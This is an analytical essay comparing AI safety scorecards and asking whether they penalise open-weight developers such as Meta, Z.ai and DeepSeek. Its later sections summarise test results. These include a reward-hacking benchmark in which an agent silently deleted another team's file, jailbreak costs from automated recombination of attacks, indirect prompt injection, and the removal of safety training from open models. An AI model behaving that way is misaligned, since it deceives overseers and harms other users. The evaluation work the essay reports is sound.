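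Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the most closely matched pair of open and closed developers. Both are Chinese, and neither had a safety framework. Z.ai publishes its flagship's weights, while Alibaba publishes only those of less capable models. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai 0.88 overall and Alibaba 0.87, with the same letter grade in five of the six domains. Both got a C- for current harms, so their scores in that domain differed by less than 0.3, which would change the overall score by less than 0.05. However, Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't, which might have offset a small penalty for openness elsewhere in Z.ai's score.

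Comparing Alibaba with DeepSeek and Mistral gives more support to the complaint. None of the three had a framework or answered the survey, and Alibaba, the closed one, scored 0.40 higher than DeepSeek and 0.54 higher than Mistral. A good deal of Mistral's gap comes from its benchmark results, which the Index takes from four outside sources. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both from Stanford, mainly measure how reliably a model handles harmful requests. TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, averages six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure. Mistral's model came last on all four. On AIR-Bench, it appropriately refused 40% of requests, compared with 86% for Alibaba's. These tests run the models with their refusals in place, so openness can't explain Mistral's poor results.

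DeepSeek's D- for current harms is harder to explain. Its model did about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on AIR-Bench (0.78 against 0.77) and TrustLLM (0.57 each), and only slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Yet Google DeepMind got a C, at least a full point higher. DeepSeek's open weights may well have counted against it, but if reviewers weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, the fine-tuning indicator could account for at most 0.48 points, less than half the difference. Google also had a better watermarking system, and DeepSeek had left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet.

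xAI scored 0.65 overall, below Z.ai, even though it kept its flagship Grok weights private and ran the service itself. It got an F for current harms despite benchmark results close to Google's. Reviewers criticised it because Grok had generated sexualised images of real people, including children.

### The same comparison in 2025

In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scores, the open-weight group of Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek averaged 1.08. The five closed developers averaged 1.84, but the gap was entirely due to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two, xAI and Alibaba, also averaged 1.08.

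In current harms, the open-weight developers did better than those two, averaging 1.33 against 1.00. DeepSeek scored 1.67 in the domain, just 0.10 behind OpenAI, although its R1 model had refused only 48% of AIR-Bench requests, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Reviewers praised the Chinese companies for following their country's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which may have helped DeepSeek. If they also penalized it for releasing its weights, the penalty can't have been decisive.

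The July 2025 edition looks worse for open developers. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37, while xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the two Chinese companies' scores. The method gave credit for self-governance and disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and companies in China had less reason to regulate themselves because China already regulated generative AI. FLI has since given reviewers summaries of the relevant Chinese rules. Meta, the only open-weight developer in the July 2025 edition that wasn't Chinese, scored well above the other two.

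### Two companies that released more

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, since its country and much of its culture stay the same. Zhipu AI went from a closed flagship to an open one. In December 2024, it and xAI had both published weights only for smaller models, and Zhipu AI ranked above xAI, which scored 0.75. By July 2025, Zhipu AI had released its flagship's weights, and it scored half as much as xAI.

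The Future of Life Institute also changed many of the indicators and grading sheets between those editions, so what looks like a penalty for openness may have another cause. By December 2025, it had raised the company's score to 1.12, 0.05 behind xAI, while the flagship was still open. In July 2026, the company overtook xAI. That recovery is hard to reconcile with a lasting penalty for opening the flagship.

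OpenAI is a weaker test because it never opened its flagship. It released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Between July and December of that year, its overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31, but its grade for current harms fell from a B to a C-.

The drop was too large for gpt-oss alone to explain. OpenAI's score for the domain fell from a B, which starts at 3.0, to 1.77 in December, a loss of at least 1.23 points. With seven equally weighted indicators, going from an A+ to an F on fine-tuning would have lowered the score by only 0.61 points. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had recorded that both gpt-oss and Google's open Gemma models lacked tamper-resistant safeguards, yet Google DeepMind scored higher, at 2.10. Anthropic's grade also fell slightly, though it hadn't released any weights. FLI's December advice to OpenAI was to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and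 to be less adversarial towards alleged victims, with no mention of gpt-oss.

### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Meta is the only company whose graded flagship went from open to closed. The December 2025 edition graded it on Llama 4 Maverick, and the July 2026 edition on Muse Spark. Its overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while the other seven companies in both editions lost an average of 0.22 points. Meta therefore gained 0.44 points relative to them.

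Closing the flagship can't have directly caused most of the rise in Meta's grade, because the fine-tuning indicator could add at most about 0.08 to the overall score. Meta also published a new safety framework on the day it introduced Muse Spark, and it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Its grades rose in four domains, but not in current harms. Some reviewers may have seen the closed model as a sign that Meta was becoming more careful, and so marked the company more generously elsewhere. But when the institute listed Meta's improvements, it mentioned more detailed work on identifying risks and a bug bounty programme covering catastrophic risks, not the closing of the weights.

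A change of 0.22 is also small compared with other changes in the Index. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, even though its flagship was open in all three editions that graded the company.

Meta's behaviour may have changed less than the closing of its flagship suggests. JC's AI Digest (2026) described Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, as Meta's first significant open release in over a year. So Meta had already gone several months without a major open release before the December edition. The main difference in July was that its most capable model was now closed.

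Meta's score in the current harms domain fell from 1.33 to a D-, a grade that covers scores from 0.7 to just under 1.0. This drop lowered its overall score by between 0.06 and 0.11. Z.ai, whose flagship was still open, rose from a D to a C- in the same domain.

The fine-tuning entry had improved, because it now listed Meta's frontier weights as protected, but reviewers probably didn't give Meta full credit for this. If all nine indicators counted equally and Meta got an A+ for fine-tuning, the other eight would have to average less than 0.6, an F, to produce a D-.

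The most likely causes of the fall are two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the lack of any benchmark results for Muse Spark. Changes to the panel, which lost two reviewers and gained one, may have contributed a little. Meta's entries on watermarking and user privacy are unlikely causes because they were almost the same in both editions.

### The New Mexico verdict and military work

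The incidents indicator covers actual or potential serious harm involving a company's AI products, and the company's response. Meta's entry was about a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's staff. A Meta spokesman called this inaccurate and accused the attorney general of "cherrypicking documents".

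The jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", cited the verdict, and mentioned incidents with sexual companion chatbots.

The allegations about chatbots clearly belong in an AI safety grade, but it's debatable how much of the verdict does. The verdict was about Meta's platforms more broadly, and Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. FLI didn't say how much of the $375 million, if any, related to AI. A reviewer who counted the whole verdict would have been grading Meta partly as a social media company, which most of its competitors in the Index aren't.

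Either way, the allegation was about whom Meta allowed to use its own chatbots. A company can make that decision badly with an open or a closed model, so the case had nothing to do with releasing weights.

The incidents indicator may even favour open-weight developers. None of the incidents that the Future of Life Institute listed for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral involved someone misusing a downloaded model. DeepSeek's entry covered its exposed database and cyberattacks against it, Z.ai's was about collecting more personal data than users had authorised, and Mistral's was about hackers stealing its source code. Lawyers and journalists can trace harm done through a company's own chatbot because it leaves records, but harm done with a private copy of a model is much harder to trace, so the developer may never be held responsible for it.

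Military use probably mattered less to Meta's grade. In November 2024 Meta exempted US defence agencies, their contractors and four close US allies from its ban on military uses of Llama. It later extended access to more countries, NATO and EU institutions. It was also developing battlefield headsets with Anduril, a US weapons company. Meta argued that open models suited military work because armed forces could fine-tune them on classified data and run them without sending anything to a third party. Openness could have hurt Meta's grade by making its models more useful to armed forces, but FLI reported that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which still got the best grade in the domain.

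### Why Muse Spark had no benchmark results

Llama 4 Maverick had results from all four benchmark sources in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition. The results were mediocre, with some very weak spots. In July 2026, Muse Spark had no results from any of the four sources, while every other company's model had results from all of them.

| Benchmark source | Llama 4 Maverick | Best result in December 2025 | Worst result in December 2025 | Muse Spark |
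| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.98, OpenAI | 0.84, xAI | Not available |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.93, OpenAI | 0.40, xAI | Not available |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.64, Anthropic | 0.60, Meta and OpenAI | Not available |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 65.1 | 38.8, Anthropic | 71.3, Alibaba | Not available |

In the Center for AI Safety's tests, Maverick had the worst score of the eight models for lying under pressure and the best for avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games. It also got the worst possible score for refusing hazardous virology questions, as did the models from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Maverick's December results, like its poor results in July 2025, help to explain Meta's D+ for current harms. However, they were better than xAI's on HELM Safety and far better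 on AIR-Bench.

The Future of Life Institute didn't say why Muse Spark's results were missing. Lack of time is an unlikely reason, because FLI collected the results between 14 and 31 May, at least five weeks after Meta introduced the model on 8 April. DeepSeek's V4 had results from all four sources, even though it came out after Muse Spark and after FLI had chosen its companies using an 11 April leaderboard.

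Lack of access more plausibly explains the missing results. AIR-Bench alone has 5,694 test prompts, too many to enter by hand in a chat window, and at first only selected partners could use Muse Spark through an API. In July, Zuckerberg announced in a post quoted in *AI 177 Part 1 Tip of the Iceberg* that a new version, Muse Spark 1.1, was available through "our new Meta Model API". The same month, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score on the Center's benchmark of political manipulation. The Center had no results for the original model, but was able to test its successor around the time Meta opened the API. This timing fits the access explanation well but doesn't prove it.

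Before Meta released Muse Spark, Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and another outside company, HandshakeAI, tried to jailbreak it. FLI listed these tests under risk assessment, where they may have helped Meta's grade. They didn't replace the missing benchmarks, because reviewers couldn't use them to compare Muse Spark with its competitors on the same questions.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it. In December 2025, HELM Safety had no result for Z.ai's open flagship, GLM-4.6. But if Muse Spark's weights had been public, anyone could have tested it without Meta's permission. A closed model with a generally available API would have been almost as easy to benchmark, so the problem was probably Meta's unusually restricted release rather than the closed weights themselves.

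The missing results could have affected Meta's grade in two ways. If reviewers ignored the four blank indicators and weighted the other five equally, the new indicators on incidents and military use made up 40% of the domain instead of 22%. If they counted the blanks as failures, results worth a C would have added about 0.15 to Meta's overall score. That is nearly twice the most Meta could have gained from the fine-tuning indicator, so keeping Muse Spark so restricted may have lowered its score by more than protecting the weights raised it.

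The next edition shouldn't have this problem. Anyone can now download Muse Spark Open and run the benchmarks on it, and Meta offers the more capable Muse Wonder through its API.

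## How do other scorecards treat Meta and open release?

Meta also does poorly on other scorecards, including one that gives companies credit for publishing weights. These scorecards have different aims from the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, so they help show whether openness lowers Meta's grades. All of them graded Meta while its flagship model was still open.

### A scorecard that rewards openness

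The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from academics led from Stanford University. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model such as Llama. The index's 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company built its flagship model, what the model is like and how people use it.

The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by frankly describing a bad practice. It gave Meta a point for its answer about which of its products' user data went into training. FLI's privacy indicator instead covers whether a company trains on such data at all.

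| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's score | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Meta ranked first in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and ninth in the latest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta lost 29 points between the last two editions, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* gave the scores as 60 and 31. Other published figures support the 31. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, which puts Meta between 31 and 33.

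Meta's score fell partly because the scoring got harder. In 2025 the Stanford team changed the indicators for the first time, making several harder to meet and adding new ones on data acquisition and usage. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were scored on the same indicators and lost 2, 5, 6 and 14 points, an average of about 7. If the new indicators lowered Meta's score by that average, more than 20 of the 29 points it lost would still need another explanation.

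Non-participation doesn't explain Meta's lower score, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among the seven companies that submitted their own reports, in Meta's case on Llama 4. Meta probably disclosed less about Llama 4 than it had about an earlier Llama model. The new questions may also have lowered Meta's score more than those of its closed rivals. In 2023, open developers had scored well partly because they disclosed more about their data, labour and computing power, so tougher questions on those subjects would take away points that more secretive companies had never earned.

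Openness can't explain the fall, because Meta's flagship was open in all three editions. If anything, publishing the weights helped. One of the 100 indicators is whether the model's weights are openly released, and others cover its size and architecture, which are hard to hide once people have the weights. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models.

Stanford's team also worded some questions to avoid penalizing open developers for things they can't know. For example, the team asks what share of use comes from businesses, but only across distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data", so Meta doesn't lose that point for being unable to see what people do with downloaded copies. FLI could do something similar with its fine-tuning indicator by asking separately what a company does on its own service and what it did to prepare a model for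 release.

One indicator measures whether companies disclose their protections against theft or unauthorised release of model weights. It fits open developers less well because those protections matter little once the weights are public, though a company could still describe how it protects models it hasn't released yet.

In 2025 the five companies with open flagship models did better as a group than the eight with closed ones in every part of the index. The published scores average 50 for the open group and 35 for the closed group. But IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, accounts for most of that gap, and the other four open developers averaged 39. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored below the closed average, so a company that publishes its weights can evidently still be secretive about much else.

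Mistral, which complained about FLI's Index, did even worse here. It lost 37 points and finished in the bottom group. Mistral didn't submit a report, so the Stanford team had to compile one, which may have lowered its score. But a bias against open weights can't explain the low score, because the index rewards openness and the team graded Mistral on a closed model, Mistral Medium 3.

### Scorecards that expect companies to protect their weights

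The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, published a very different assessment in 2023. Before that year's AI Safety Summit, the UK government listed 42 good practices for developers of the most advanced AI, and six companies published their safety policies at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list. They gave each company two points for every practice its policy met, one for every practice it might have met, and none for the rest.

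Meta got 48%, an F and the lowest score of the six companies. Amazon was next with 58%, and Anthropic led with 82%. Meta did well on research into AI's risks but lost points mainly in the sections on security, including securing model weights, and on preventing and monitoring misuse.

Meta probably lost some of those points because of open release. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues connected Meta's result with the debate over publishing weights, and quoted the government's view that developers who publish weights can't use many of the methods for preventing misuse. But they didn't say how many points Meta lost for that reason. A company with closed models could lose points on security too. The reviewers wanted Microsoft, for example, to show more commitment to measures such as requiring several people to authorise access to its weights. Meta could have adopted that measure for models it hadn't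 released.

Openness could have caused Meta's F, but probably not its whole gap with the leaders. Meta scored about 40 of 84 points and needed 42 for an E, so meeting one more practice in full would have been enough. To match Google DeepMind's 75%, it would have needed about 23 more points. The 42 practices were in nine sections, so two sections of average length would have been worth only about 19 points together, and Meta is unlikely to have lost all of those by publishing weights.

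None of the six companies was prepared to respond to serious misuse by measures such as rapidly withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, although most of them controlled access to their best models. This practice is one of the hardest for an open-weight developer to meet, but all six companies failed it, so it made no difference to the ranking.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the review, also made AI Lab Watch, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. AI Lab Watch scored companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. Stein-Perlman (2025) expressed worry on the site that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

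The first version of AI Lab Watch addressed weight release more explicitly than FLI does. A company could meet its criterion by keeping its most powerful models private or offering them through an API, or by naming a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. The second option was reasonable because it allowed a company to publish a low-risk model and still meet the criterion.

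Other criteria in the same category didn't include such an alternative. They gave credit for checking customers' identities and enforcing rules on users, which nobody can do consistently for downloaded copies. Readers complained that this penalized open release even for models that posed little risk at the time. One reader who at first disagreed reread the criteria and concluded that they contained a bug. This is the clearest case in these scorecards of a requirement that open-weight developers couldn't meet and that made no allowance for how dangerous the model was.

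Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. The new version still covered security, grading companies on whether they were preparing to protect their weights and code from even the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. One company scored 5%, another 3%, and the other five zero, so publishing weights could hardly have put Meta behind its competitors on security.

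The percentages are weak evidence. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weightings "largely judgment calls". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, but says its numbers are better than any available substitute. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it can't be used to judge Meta's current safety framework or any of the Muse models.

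### Do open-weight models behave less safely?

Tests of the models themselves are a useful check on these company grades. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in a new set of tests.

The tests come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks measure, among other things, how well models resist requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but publishes the results for each model.

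One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means fooling the scoring system or breaking rules to reach a goal instead of doing a task properly. In one case, an AI agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best models, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The four open-weight models did badly as a group, cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, but the two worst results came from closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

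Neither Faisal nor Gray Swan's home page gives a result for a Meta model, so the headline isn't evidence about Meta. The sample of open models is also small, and the individual figures are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

A model's tendency to cheat, called reward hacking, depends on how the developer trained it, so the result would be the same if the developer had kept the weights private. The open developers may have done less to train this tendency out, or may have had less money to spend on doing so. A low score for either reason would be fair and would not penalize openness.

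The other results are mixed. In a public contest Gray Swan ran in November, attackers broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate among 24 models. The lowest was 0.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Nemotron also did very badly against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test.

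Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's poor results suggest that these ties haven't led Gray Swan to treat it leniently.

SaferAI found a starker difference between GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Z.ai could have trained its model to refuse more, so the result reflects its choice of safeguards as well as its decision to release the weights. The result wouldn't affect a SaferAI company rating, which depends only on the company's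 safety framework.

Over a longer period, risk seems to depend more on the developer than on whether the model is open. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which tracked model families for a year, found consistently low risk for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, which is closed. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, all known for open-weight models, became riskier in hacking, biology and chemistry, then improved.

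Some studies include only open or only closed models, so they can't show which kind is safer. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco and found serious weaknesses in all of them, especially when an attacker continued over several messages. That is a good reason for a business to add its own protections, but it doesn't show that open models are worse than closed ones, which the study didn't test.

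All these tests also mostly examine models with their refusals in place, so they leave out much of the risk of open release.

### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to get past them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, describes its test of four closed models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, built a tool that recombined them automatically, and then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

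FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

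These estimates are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tool, and an expert could probably do better. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a model that withstood the attacks isn't necessarily secure.

FAR.AI tested no open-weight models and none of Meta's, but its method shows why open-weight and closed models are hard to rank on one scale: an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports a pilot test of how readily models help terrorists, concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models.

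In 2023, Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the safety training from Llama 2. That is more than FAR.AI's price for Grok and similar to its price for Gemini, so a closed model isn't necessarily expensive to misuse. But the figures measure different things. A much larger model would cost more to fine-tune and run than Llama 2 did. On the other hand, xAI can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, while an altered copy of an open model keeps working, and whoever altered it can share it so that nobody else has to pay to remove the safety training.

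FAR.AI points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure capable model available. As long as Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break, an open model that is no better at dangerous tasks may not add much risk.

But FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a known defence. If xAI and Google adopted those defences, releasing an open model of similar ability would add more risk than it does now.

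FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on the defences, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI. Meta could try to meet that standard for Muse Wonder, which it offers through its own service, but it couldn't guarantee that every copy of Muse Spark Open would meet it. A government agency that hosted the open model could add its own filters and monitoring, so it would be fairest to test the complete system the agency planned to use. A rule based only on the downloaded weights would exclude open models even when the buyer had protected them well.

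### Where the scorecards agree about Meta

Scorecards with different aims put Meta in a similar position. Among Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, Meta came fourth in both FLI's July 2026 Index and Stanford's latest edition. SaferAI put it third, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Leverhulme review, which didn't include xAI, put Meta behind the other three. All four scorecards placed Meta below both Anthropic and OpenAI.

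Stanford's result is the most useful of these for judging the complaint that scorecards penalize open release. Its index gives credit for publishing weights and isn't designed around catastrophic risk, yet Meta still did poorly, so it is hard to attribute Meta's reputation entirely to graders who dislike open release. The result doesn't prove that FLI graded Meta correctly, since a company could be secretive about its training data and still be careful about safety.

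The two indexes show Meta's transparency moving in opposite directions, but they start from different dates and measure different things. FLI raised Meta's information sharing grade from an F in December 2024 to a D- a year later, while Meta's score in Stanford's index fell by about half between May 2024 and December 2025. FLI's domain includes lobbying and voluntary commitments, and many of Stanford's indicators are about training data, computing power and use, so Meta could improve on FLI's measures while getting worse on Stanford's.

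Different aims also explain most of the disagreement over weights. Stanford gives a point for releasing them because outsiders can learn more about the model. FLI's fine-tuning indicator counts the same release against a company because outsiders can remove the safeguards. Nobody disputes that Meta published Llama 4's weights, and both assessments of that release can be right.

How much danger the release added is a question of fact, but these scorecards didn't measure it. The Leverhulme review scored written policies, Stanford's index scored disclosure, and neither Gray Swan's published highlights nor FAR.AI's leaderboard included a maliciously altered Llama model. The scorecards support the view that Meta had weaknesses besides openness, but they can't show whether FLI's penalty for openness was the right size.
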